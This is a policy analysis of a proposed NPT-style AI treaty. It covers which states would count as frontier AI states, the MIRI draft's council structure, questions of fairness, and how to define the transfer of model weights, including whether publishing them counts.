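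The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI models. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter citing Epoch AI, counts 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025, 62 from China, 9 from South Korea, 6 from Europe and 2 from the United Kingdom. Poleg reports that by August 2026 the two countries accounted for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would probably need a couple of years if both paused.

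The distribution of chips is similar. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Applying these shares to Stanford HAI's world total gives roughly 12.3 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 1.7 million for China. The rest of the world would have about 3.1 million, so at most three other countries could have at least a million each. These figures are rough because the two sources do not cover exactly the same period.

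The United Arab Emirates is a useful test case because it is acquiring chips much faster than it is producing leading models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists an announced 5-gigawatt project there, which could power about 3.5 million H100 chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. An earlier version of the forecast predicts gigawatt-scale sites in France and one of more than 500 megawatts in the United Kingdom by 2031.

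| State | Named list (US and China) | Released model above 10^25 FLOP before 2026 | One million H100-equivalents installed | Capability test at the level of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Probably, but the proof may depend on company records | Yes | Depends on how far behind the leader a state may be |
| United Kingdom | No | Only if Google DeepMind counts as British | Probably not | Only if Google DeepMind counts as British |
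| France | No | Uncertain; depends on the training figures of its developer Mistral | Probably not yet | No |
| UAE | No | Probably not | Uncertain now; likely if the announced site opens | No |

Only the United States clearly qualifies under every definition. China's case is weaker, although any serious treaty would need China as a party. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, the best-known Chinese model of early 2025, which would not meet the 10^25 test. Another Chinese developer probably did meet it, but the status of one of a treaty's two main parties should not depend on an estimate.

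Whether China qualifies under the chip threshold depends on the number chosen. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, of which 1.3 million came from legal purchases and domestic production. If the threshold were 1.5 million, China would qualify only if the count included chips smuggled in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's range for the smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so negotiators could not be sure of China's total.

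The words "installed and operating" also matter, because published tallies can include planned sites. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the UAE with 23.1 million, France with 2.4 million and China with 400,000. The American figure is more than twice Stanford HAI's total for the world, so the tally must include planned sites. If a treaty used these numbers, France and the UAE would qualify and China would not. The Chinese figure is probably far too low, since the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese AI clusters are lower-bound estimates because outsiders can see little of the country's computing infrastructure.

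The named list would probably work best for a treaty signed in late 2026. It agrees with most of the evidence and doesn't require either government to prove anything. But it works only while the ranking stays roughly the same.

### Equal limits and unequal power in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft needs no definition of a frontier AI state because its limits on training are the same for an American company as for an Emirati one. But it gives the United States and China much more power than other states. Article III makes them the initial members of an Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the head of the technical body and approves challenge inspections, which investigate suspected violations. New Council decisions require consensus, and each Council member can veto decisions by the technical body.

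Scher and colleagues say the Council emulates the "NPT's Board of Governors". The comparison is loose, because that board belongs to the IAEA and has 35 members, none of which has a veto.

The inequality extends to individual training runs. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would therefore need permission from both governments, while France could not block a run in either country. The United States and China must, however, accept each other's inspectors on the same terms.

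Other states may join the Council later, and Scher and colleagues leave the choice to negotiation. But if adding a member requires consensus, as the text suggests, either founder could block it. The Council may also invite selected parties to take part in its debates, without giving them a vote.

The draft treaty from the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies shares power more widely. Its fifteen-member council consists of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten members elected by all the parties for two-year terms. Most decisions need only a majority. A conference in which every party has one vote sets overall policy and adopts the budget. The five permanent members are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, so Britain, France and Russia would have guaranteed seats for reasons unrelated to AI, while South Korea and the UAE would have to win elections.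 The MIRI draft does not give Britain, France and Russia these seats.

A true two-class treaty would go further than either text by letting the United States and China continue training larger models if they promised not to share them, while all other states gave up trying. The MIRI draft removes that freedom from all parties, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among its costs. This may overstate the loss, because American companies would keep the models they had already trained while the limits stopped others from training equivalents. The leading states could no longer extend their advantage through larger training runs, however.

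The MIRI draft also allows inspection methods to vary by site, with less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive ones. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might see this as unfair.

### The fairness objection

The main moral objection to dividing states into two classes is that it gives a permanent right to those that were first. Critics of the NPT call its classes the nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", and much of the non-nuclear world shared their unease. When the United Nations voted on the treaty in June 1968, 95 states voted in favour, 4 voted against and 21 abstained. The IAEA lists Argentina, Brazil, France and India among the abstainers.

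Some governments that made these complaints were hiding other motives. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2009) describes India's dual strategy of developing weapons while criticising the non-proliferation regime as discriminatory. China made the same complaint in 1968 and later joined the treaty as one of the five privileged states. But a government can have selfish reasons for making a sound argument, and the NPT does treat states differently. The better replies to the complaint explain what the excluded states get in return.

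Privileged states can give something in return by accepting some of the same burdens as other parties. Timerbaev recounts that India, Brazil, Sweden and others wanted safeguards to apply to the nuclear powers too. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those directly linked to national security, and Britain followed. Inspectors visited few of these sites because the agency had little money, but Timerbaev believes the offers helped answer the charge that the treaty was discriminatory. In an AI treaty, frontier AI states could open their data centres to inspection and guarantee other parties access to their models.

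Such a bargain would be harder to strike for AI because the forbidden object is also a commercial product. The NPT bars Japan from building warheads but lets it sell nuclear power stations. A two-class AI treaty would bar Japanese companies from training the best models while American competitors sold such models in Japan. West Germany, Japan, Italy and Belgium argued in the 1960s that even inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. Timerbaev thought this argument was a cover for deeper objections to the treaty, but it would be reasonable in the case of AI.

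Another reply is that everyone is safer when fewer states have the technology, including the states without it. Whether this holds for AI depends on the danger. If the main worry is that terrorists or reckless governments will misuse powerful models, limiting those models to two careful states would help. If a superintelligence built by anyone could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, a treaty that lets two states continue development would not remove the risk. Someone who accepts MIRI's view should therefore reject two classes of states on safety grounds, whatever they think about fairness.

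A time limit could make the privileges of frontier AI states easier for other states to accept. Drafters of an AI treaty could make the frontier and non-frontier classes expire unless the parties voted to renew them. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members made it permanent. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* records that in 1968 Australia's prime minister did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for that long without knowing how his region would develop. A term of about five years would suit the pace of AI better.

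### The rush to qualify

Reopening the classes has its own drawback, because states would know that they could still get into the better one. Suppose a treaty signed in 2027 recognised every state that had a million H100-equivalents by 1 January 2029. Governments near the threshold would have up to two years to buy more chips, and chip sellers would encourage them to do so. Some governments would build data centres mainly to gain the status, which would accelerate the build-up the treaty was meant to restrain.

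The UAE could respond especially quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the UAE and the United States as the most competitive countries for data centres, largely because major projects move fastest there. A training threshold would create a similar incentive to start one very large run before the deadline, perhaps with less time for safety testing.

A cut-off date in the past, like the NPT's date of 1 January 1967, prevents states from racing to qualify, but only if they did not anticipate it. Once governments expect negotiations, they may race to build capacity in case the eventual cut-off lets them qualify. Drafters can reduce this risk by choosing a date before the first public proposal and using data that already exist. They would still have to accept that some state just below the threshold will resent its exclusion, as India resented not being recognised as a nuclear-weapon state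 under the NPT.

### States outside the treaty

A state that rejects its class can stay out of the treaty, since the NPT does not bind non-parties. The disadvantages of staying out have not always lasted. According to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which supplier states coordinate their export rules, agreed in 2008 to permit nuclear trade with India. India gained an important benefit of membership while keeping its weapons and remaining outside the treaty.

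The MIRI draft relies more on the distinction between parties and non-parties, and is meant to put non-parties at a disadvantage. In a post on states outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes offering new members access to the coalition's computing clusters, with technical assistance and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Besides refusing to sell chips to non-members, members could ban imports of those states' AI services. The team expects these states' stock of useful chips to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete.

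This pressure would work best on countries with few chips, which would feel the ban on sales almost at once. The UAE, by contrast, could keep using its large stock for several years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. It also warns that AI researchers might move to non-parties, and that a member might secretly place forbidden work there. Members would have to monitor even a harmless non-party.

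Taiwan is hard to classify because many governments do not recognise it as a state and China would oppose its joining the treaty as one. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI treaty that denied chips and chip-making equipment to every non-party would need a similar arrangement from the start, or it would cut off Taiwan, which makes most of the chips its members use.

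## What counts as transferring a model

A definition of transfer covers the object, the act that passes it on, the recipient, and the change in who controls it. The NPT does not define "transfer", though a definition is hardly necessary for warheads.

The sender of a model keeps a copy, unlike a state that gives away a warhead, and sending it is quick. A model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training, mainly weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link delivers it in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes.

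### Which parts of the definition survive

Of the elements in the NPT's ban on transfer, the idea of a recipient applies best to AI models. Unless a developer publishes the weights, a copy ends up with particular people on particular machines, so a treaty's rules can depend on who receives it. The idea of an act of transfer also applies, although the act takes more forms. Someone can send a file, carry a drive across a border, or give away the password to a server.

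A warhead is a single physical object, but a model can stay practically the same even after every byte of its file has changed. A treaty therefore needs a rule for deciding when two files contain the same model.

A state that transfers a warhead no longer has it, while the sender of a model can keep a copy. The NPT's text does not require the sender to lose anything, so a state that could duplicate a warhead and give the duplicate to an ally would plainly breach Article I. But the loss gave states a reason to keep their warheads, and it meant an inspector could find one missing. It also made a transfer reversible. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996. By contrast, a laboratory that returns a model can keep a copy, and nobody can prove that it hasn't.

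A treaty can define the transfer of weights by what the recipient gains rather than what the sender loses, so that a transfer is complete when the recipient can run the model without the sender's continuing consent. By this test, a customer who uses a model over a network has not received it, because the provider can end the service. A sender who hands over a copy still has the model but can no longer refuse the recipient's use of it. A recipient who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers build in against uses such as weapons design.

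### Export and release in American law

Export controls have long had to define exports of things that people can copy. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, which cover items with both civil and military uses, a sender can export something and still keep it. The regulations define an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", including by email. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, whether through inspection, speech or writing, is a "deemed export" to that person's country.

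Two further rules are useful for models. A "transfer (in-country)" is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the item stays where it is. Anyone who knowingly supplies a password or key that opens a controlled file needs the same permission as they would to supply the file itself.

The regulations also contain an exclusion for encrypted data, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if four conditions hold:

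- the data are unclassified;
- the sender secures them with end-to-end encryption;
- the cryptography meets a US government standard or is at least as effective;
- nobody intentionally stores the data in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

End-to-end encryption here means that the data stay encrypted from the originator to the intended recipient, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt them. The originator and the recipient may be the same person, so a company can send a file to itself. Someone who can access the data only in encrypted form has not received an export.

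This reasoning suits weights well. A terabyte of encrypted weights is useless without the key, which may be only 32 bytes long, so a government needs to control the key rather than the encrypted file. However, the exclusion covers sending, taking and storing, and does not mention running the model. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who can copy them at that point has the model.

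### The rise and fall of ECCN 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the first American rule to apply export controls to model weights themselves. It created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 for the parameters of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, and defined parameters as any values learned during training. The operation count included later fine-tuning but not collecting and curating training data. The bureau saw no point in a lower threshold, because weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

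An exporter needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for recipients in the United States and 18 listed partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in those places could also hold the weights in most other countries. In either case, the recipient had to meet security conditions. For other destinations, the bureau would normally refuse a licence. The rule added no limits on using a model over a network.

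The rule did not cover published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, since an adversary would have no reason to steal a model weaker than one it could download. The effective threshold could therefore rise whenever somebody published a strong enough model, without anyone deciding to change the rule.

Weights trained abroad also fell under the rule if the developer used certain chips subject to American controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security covered these weights by adapting a rule about factories. It treated the chips as a "major component" of a plant and the weights as the plant's product.

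The bureau never enforced the control. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The under secretary responsible told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the department had only started to withdraw the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

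ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. A new interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed it along with most of the old rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The new rule covers access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that a company renting out computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it sent the customer no item. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. The bureau's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention weights.

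As of late 2026, the United States has no export classification specifically for model weights, though its general rules on forbidden users and uses can still apply to them. A treaty drafter can borrow the definitions in 4E091, but there is no record of how exporters and officials would have applied them.

### Transfer in two other arms treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids every party to transfer chemical weapons "directly or indirectly, to anyone". Like the NPT, it does not define "transfer", but it defines chemical weapons more carefully. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This test would work badly for model weights, because the same file can serve a hospital and a weapons laboratory, and a limit on quantity means little when the holder can make more copies.

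A more useful provision of the convention allows a party to send the most tightly controlled chemicals only to another party, and bars the recipient from passing them on to a third state. A ban on onward transfer matters even more for weights, because a recipient can give others copies and still keep its own.

Article 2 of the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates trade in conventional weapons such as tanks and missiles, defines "transfer" as export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering. The treaty does not define those five activities, and governments disagreed during the negotiations about whether gifts and loans were included. The article excludes weapons that a state moves abroad for its own use, such as tanks that an army takes to a foreign base, provided that the state keeps ownership.

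That exclusion separates moving a thing from giving it away, and an AI treaty needs to make the same distinction. For weights, access in usable form is a better test than ownership, because a developer still owns its model after someone else has a working copy.

### Copies that stay inside the company

If an American developer copies its best model to its own data centre in Ireland, American law treats this as an export unless the encryption exclusion applies. By analogy with the Arms Trade Treaty, it would not be a transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a middle position in 2025. It allowed American developers to store models abroad under security conditions, because it accepted that they might have to do so to serve foreign customers well.

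A treaty should not count hosting a model in a foreign data center as a transfer as long as only the developer can obtain the decrypted weights. Control of the machines matters more than ownership of the building. If a local contractor's staff can copy the files, the contractor has received the model. The host government is also a potential recipient, because it can send police to seize the weights. A treaty can require a party not to seize foreign weights, but it cannot bind a non-party, so putting a usable copy in a non-party's territory should count as a transfer to that state.

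If the same developer hires a foreign engineer in San Francisco and lets her work with the weights, this could count as an export to her home country under the general rule on deemed exports. The 2025 rule waived its licence requirement for such employees if their company was headquartered in the United States or one of the listed partners.

Limiting the number of people who can copy the weights, whatever their nationality, protects the developer better than the deemed-export rule does. The argument for keeping the rule is that a government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, for instance through their families, but governments also recruit spies among other countries' citizens. The engineer's access is not a transfer while she uses it for her employer's work. If she takes a copy to another laboratory, she is the one making a transfer.

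### Altered and incomplete copies

Engineers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a trillion-parameter model from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, usually with a modest loss of quality. The compressed file would not match an inspector's digital fingerprint of the original, but the recipient could do almost everything with it that the original allowed, so sending it is clearly a transfer. The 2025 rule likewise specified that models trained abroad would remain controlled after fine-tuning or quantization.

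The same applies to a fine-tuned derivative, which is the original model with its weights adjusted by further training. If a little extra training produced a legally new model, anyone could evade the treaty by fine-tuning a model before transferring it. A treaty should therefore define a model by the model it was derived from and add up all the training in its history.

Adding up training operations is less simple when the base model is public, because everybody already has most of the final product. The 2025 rule exempted modified versions of published models if the additional training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The MIRI draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations, 1/200 of the bureau's minimum allowance. The bureau wanted to avoid restricting ordinary users of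 open models, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop models from becoming more capable.

An add-on file contains only the changes to a model's weights. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, engineers leave the original weights as they are and train a small correction. For a d × k matrix of weights, the correction is the product of two thin matrices containing r(d + k) numbers in total, where r is a small number the engineers choose. If d and k are both 16,384 and r is 16, the correction has 524,288 numbers, while the full matrix has about 268 million, 512 times as many. At that ratio, the add-on for a trillion-parameter model would have about 2 billion numbers. At 8 bits each, it would cross the 10-gigabit link in under two seconds.

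An add-on does nothing without its base model, so whether sending one counts as a transfer depends on what the recipient already has. It is a transfer if the recipient has the base model and the two together make a controlled model that the recipient could not run before. Otherwise, if the recipient lacks the base model, sending the add-on is at most assistance until the recipient obtains the base model.

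Developers save checkpoints, or copies of the weights, at intervals during training. A checkpoint saved partway through is a complete working model, though less capable than the final one. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a checkpoint saved at 9 × 10^25 would not be controlled. Yet a recipient with the training code and data could finish the run in a month with about 3,900 H100 chips, on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed. Doing the whole run in a month would take ten times as many. Sending such a checkpoint should count as a transfer if the developer planned to take the run past the threshold. The planned total is usually on record, because developers set a computing budget before they start.

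The other kind is a fragment of the file, such as half of the model's layers. A fragment is useless by itself, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor takes the view that a transfer requires all the key components, which would suggest that sending a fragment is not a transfer. But the sender can deliver the rest later. The sender can even make each delivery unrecognisable by generating a random file as long as the weights file, combining the two bit by bit, and sending the random file and the result separately. Each file alone is noise, but the recipient can combine them to restore the model exactly. A rule based on the percentage of weights in each delivery would therefore miss both. The sensible rule is to treat related deliveries as one act, which is complete when the recipient has enough to run the model.

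### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student does not receive the teacher's weights and may have a different size and design. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That month OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. Both companies have a commercial interest in these accusations, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the students improved.

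Even a strict limit on training might not prevent a campaign of that size. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the campaign would produce about 3.2 × 10^10 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a student with 100 billion parameters once on all the tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^22 operations. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to approve such a run, but it would use less than a fifth of the draft's allowance for further training of an existing model. The 2025 rule would not have helped much either, because it counted the operations used to train the student and, on the most natural reading, left out the teacher's computation in producing the examples.

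Covert distillation should not count as a transfer. The teacher model's owner has not knowingly given anyone a model. The student's developer has built one, which falls under any limits the treaty sets on training or possession. A broader definition would also be unworkable, because the web contains so much AI-written text that almost every new model learns something from the outputs of older ones.

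The conclusion is different if the model's owner cooperates. A developer that produced millions of answers so that a foreign partner could train an equivalent model on them would be transferring its model indirectly. It would be worth copying the NPT's words "directly, or indirectly" to cover this case. Equivalence would be hard to prove, however, because the new model can match the original at writing software and be much weaker at biology.

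### Theft and takeovers

A state whose warhead is stolen has not transferred it, even though the thief has acquired it. The same should hold for model weights, although their owner may never notice the theft because copying leaves the original in place. A government could abuse this exception by telling a laboratory to leave a server open, letting an ally copy the model, and then reporting a theft. The definition of transfer should therefore cover knowingly letting someone take the weights. Carelessness is better handled by a separate duty to guard them.

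The sale of a company is the reverse case, because control changes while the file stays where it is. A foreign buyer that acquires all of a developer's shares can order the staff to send it a copy the next day. Under the American concept of an in-country transfer, a change of user can matter even if nothing moves. The exception in the 2025 rule also depended on where a company's ultimate parent had its headquarters, so a developer could have lost the exception through a takeover. A treaty should treat a sale as a transfer if it gives the buyer the power to obtain the weights, which a 5 per cent stake normally would not. A sale between two companies in the same country can be left to national law, since the same government remains responsible for the model.

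### A model clause

A clause along these lines would give Miotti's ban on transfer the definition it lacks, and drafters could add it to the MIRI draft, whose definitions cover neither "transfer" nor "weights":

> A "covered model" is an AI model trained with more than the agreed number of operations, counting the training of every earlier version from which it descends. A copy remains the same model whatever its format or precision, and after any further training. A person transfers a covered model by knowingly enabling another person, directly or indirectly, to run it without the holder's continuing consent, including by supplying files, missing parts, add-on files, passwords or decryption keys. Related deliveries count as one act. A person who gains the power to obtain the weights by acquiring a company receives a transfer, and placing a usable copy in the territory of a non-party is a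 transfer to that state. A holder does not make a transfer by storing or running a covered model in the territory of a Party, or by giving its employees access for its own work, if nobody else can obtain the weights in usable form. No Party shall transfer a covered model to a non-party or to anyone in a non-party's jurisdiction, or permit anyone in its own jurisdiction to do so. Each Party shall ensure that recipients in its jurisdiction observe the same rule.

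The clause does not mention loss, so a sender cannot defend itself by saying it still has the model. The word "knowingly" protects victims of theft, but it also makes a breach harder to prove, especially if a government has staged the theft.

The clause does not cover covert distillation. It also leaves out a checkpoint saved just below the threshold, because paragraph 1 counts the operations already used. Drafters could count the planned total instead, but that would mean relying on the developer's records. A model trained below the threshold with better methods would also fall outside the clause, however capable it was.

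The clause does not cover what happens when a host state leaves the treaty. A copy lawfully in its territory would then be in a non-party, although nobody had transferred it. The treaty could require the developer to delete the copy before the withdrawal took effect, but inspectors could not be certain that no other copy remained.

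## Whether publishing weights is a transfer

A developer who publishes a model's weights makes them available for anyone to copy, without sending them to anyone in particular. A government that wanted to stop this could argue that a clause copied from Article I of the NPT, banning transfer to "any recipient whatsoever", covers publication. On this argument, publication is the widest possible transfer because it puts the weights within everyone's reach. The argument assumes that putting something within people's reach amounts to transferring it to them.

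### What the negotiators meant by "any recipient whatsoever"

Before the NPT, the US Atomic Energy Act prohibited the transfer of nuclear weapons "to another country". PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) points out that the treaty's phrase is wider and covers military alliances and groups of countries. In the mid-1960s the United States and its NATO allies were considering a multilateral force, a nuclear-armed fleet that several of them would jointly own and crew. The Soviet Union regarded this as proliferation even if Washington kept a veto over firing the weapons.

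Shaker (2016), in a history of the negotiations written around 1980, describes a compromise in which the United States gave up the option of joint ownership and the Soviet Union stopped insisting that existing nuclear arrangements within NATO end. In written answers to its allies, which Alberque (2017) dates to 28 April 1967, the United States confirmed that the treaty would bar transfer to any recipient, "including a multilateral entity".

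Some delegates also worried about private recipients. In 1966 Malta noted that the American and Soviet drafts did not prohibit transfers to individuals or to bodies other than states. The United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, warned that companies and private individuals could become a loophole. The final text does not specify types of recipient, and Shaker reads it as covering states, groups of states, individuals and companies, whether or not the countries involved have joined the treaty. The text also rules out giving nuclear weapons to a United Nations peacekeeping force.

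The first premise therefore holds, since anyone who might download a model falls within the phrase. But the negotiators were deciding who may receive a warhead, and they had no reason to ask whether offering one to the whole world would count as a transfer, because no state would do that.

### Whether an offer to everyone is a transfer

The second premise is slightly too strong. Anyone can download the weights, but running a large model takes chips that most people would need to rent. Some developers also attach licence conditions, which do little to stop a determined user who already has the file. The premise is still true of governments, companies and well-funded armed groups, which are the recipients that would matter most for a treaty.

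A developer could reply that publishing weights is not a transfer because it has no identified recipient. The NPT's history weakens this reply somewhat. In 1967 the United Arab Republic proposed adding "in any form whatsoever" to Article I, explaining that a transfer might be a gift or a sale, permanent or temporary. The United States and the Soviet Union rejected the addition as unnecessary, saying the article already ruled out proliferation in any form. Shaker also adopts a definition by the law professor Eric Stein, under which a nuclear-weapon state may not give others enough access to its warheads that they could take them away. By that standard, a state that left a warhead in an open field would be in breach before anyone collected it. Publishing weights is similar, though Stein was explaining the ban on transferring control, and his definition does not bind any government.

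Intention causes less difficulty, because developers normally publish weights deliberately. A developer may not want a particular armed group to have the model, but it knows that the group can download it. The United Arab Republic warned that drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not deal with transfers through negligence, and the final text does not mention them either. This omission rarely matters for published weights.

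The developer could also argue that a transfer is incomplete until somebody receives the object. Article II of the NPT, which bans receipt, suggests that a transfer involves both giving and receiving. For a popular model, the first download would come within minutes of publication, so the argument matters mainly for proving a breach. Inspectors can see that a file is on a public website, but they may never find out who copied it. A rule that banned offering the weights would be much easier to enforce.

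The argument is thus a reasonable reading of the NPT's purpose and a less certain reading of its words. A drafter can avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to the definition of transfer:

> Making the weights of a covered model available to the public is a transfer to every State, whether or not anyone downloads them.

"The public" would have to include a website that asks users to register and then approves all of them.

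### The exemption for published information

Export-control rules, by contrast, generally exempt published technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines control technology as well as equipment, but they exempt information "in the public domain", meaning information available without restrictions on its further spread. The US Export Administration Regulations similarly exclude most published, unclassified technology and software. Requiring a licence to export information that foreigners can already read would achieve little, and the exemption lets scientists publish without asking permission.

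If an AI treaty copied this exemption, a party could escape the ban by publishing, because the exemption depends only on whether information is public, not on how it became public. Suppose the treaty forbids an American developer to send a covered model to a laboratory in a non-party. If the developer instead puts the weights on a public website, they enter the public domain and the treaty no longer controls them. The laboratory can then download them lawfully.

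The exemption does less damage in the nuclear field because governments keep weapon designs secret under other laws, and a published design is of little use without fissile material. A model's weights, by contrast, are the finished product, and in most countries no secrecy law covers them.

Secrecy laws can also fail once information gets out. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. A newspaper published similar information while the case was pending, and the government dropped the case as moot. Scher and colleagues note that this left unresolved whether the law the government relied on violated the constitutional protection of speech.

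A treaty could keep the useful part of the exemption by limiting it to weights that were already public when the treaty took effect. American rules offer a precedent, since they continue to control files for 3D-printing a gun even after somebody posts them online. A treaty limit couldn't remove copies of an unlawfully published model from private drives, but it would stop large companies in member states from hosting the file.

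### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2026 the best open-weight models were months behind the leading closed ones, not the many years that would let a treaty ignore publication. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 29 May estimate by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson that the lag had averaged four months since January. That corresponds to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

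The gap depends on what the tests measure. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, open models trailed by about seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on cyberattack and defence skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the two models four to seven months behind. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The cyber gap narrowed while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly, so it isn't clear that open models are catching up overall.

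Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. The analysis also mentions that tests could overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse.

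The table shows some open-weight models from Epoch AI's data up to May 2026, with a leading closed model for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training FLOP | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
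| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI, China | April 2026 | No estimate | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (closed) | OpenAI, United States | April 2026 | No estimate | 159.4 |

A treaty that banned private transfers but allowed publication would therefore delay a recipient by only a few months, because a laboratory that could not lawfully obtain a closed model could soon download one about as good. The table also shows why a ban on publication would depend more on China's membership than on any other country's. If China stayed out, its developers could publish strong models for everyone, including users in member states.

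### What governments had done by late 2026

No government appears to have banned open-weight publication outright by late 2026. China came closest to signalling that it might. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source, which many observers took as a promise that releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next theme was "security and controllability" and concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. A Chinese proposal for new export controls then raised fears that the supply of open models would end. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the models, but was not doing so.

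In the United States, the short-lived export control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, never covered published weights. The administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company earlier in 2026, with little justification according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. American debate about publishing weights was still hypothetical in November, when Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

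### Why a recall would fail

A developer can delete its download page, and a government can order websites to do the same, but neither can delete the copies people have already saved, and those people can make more. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, since people need them to run or retrain a large model.

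This makes mistakes hard to correct. Testers sometimes discover a dangerous ability months after a model's release. The provider of a hosted model can then block the relevant requests for every customer at once, but the publisher of an open one can only offer a safer version and hope people switch. Users can also remove an open model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. The benefits of publication are also hard to withdraw. If Beijing stopped new releases, foreign companies could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded.

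The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues leaves public models in use but limits their further training. Article II counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and a post-training run may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. That is about 1.7 per cent of the computation used to train Kimi K2.5, so nobody could lawfully turn it into a far larger model in a single run.

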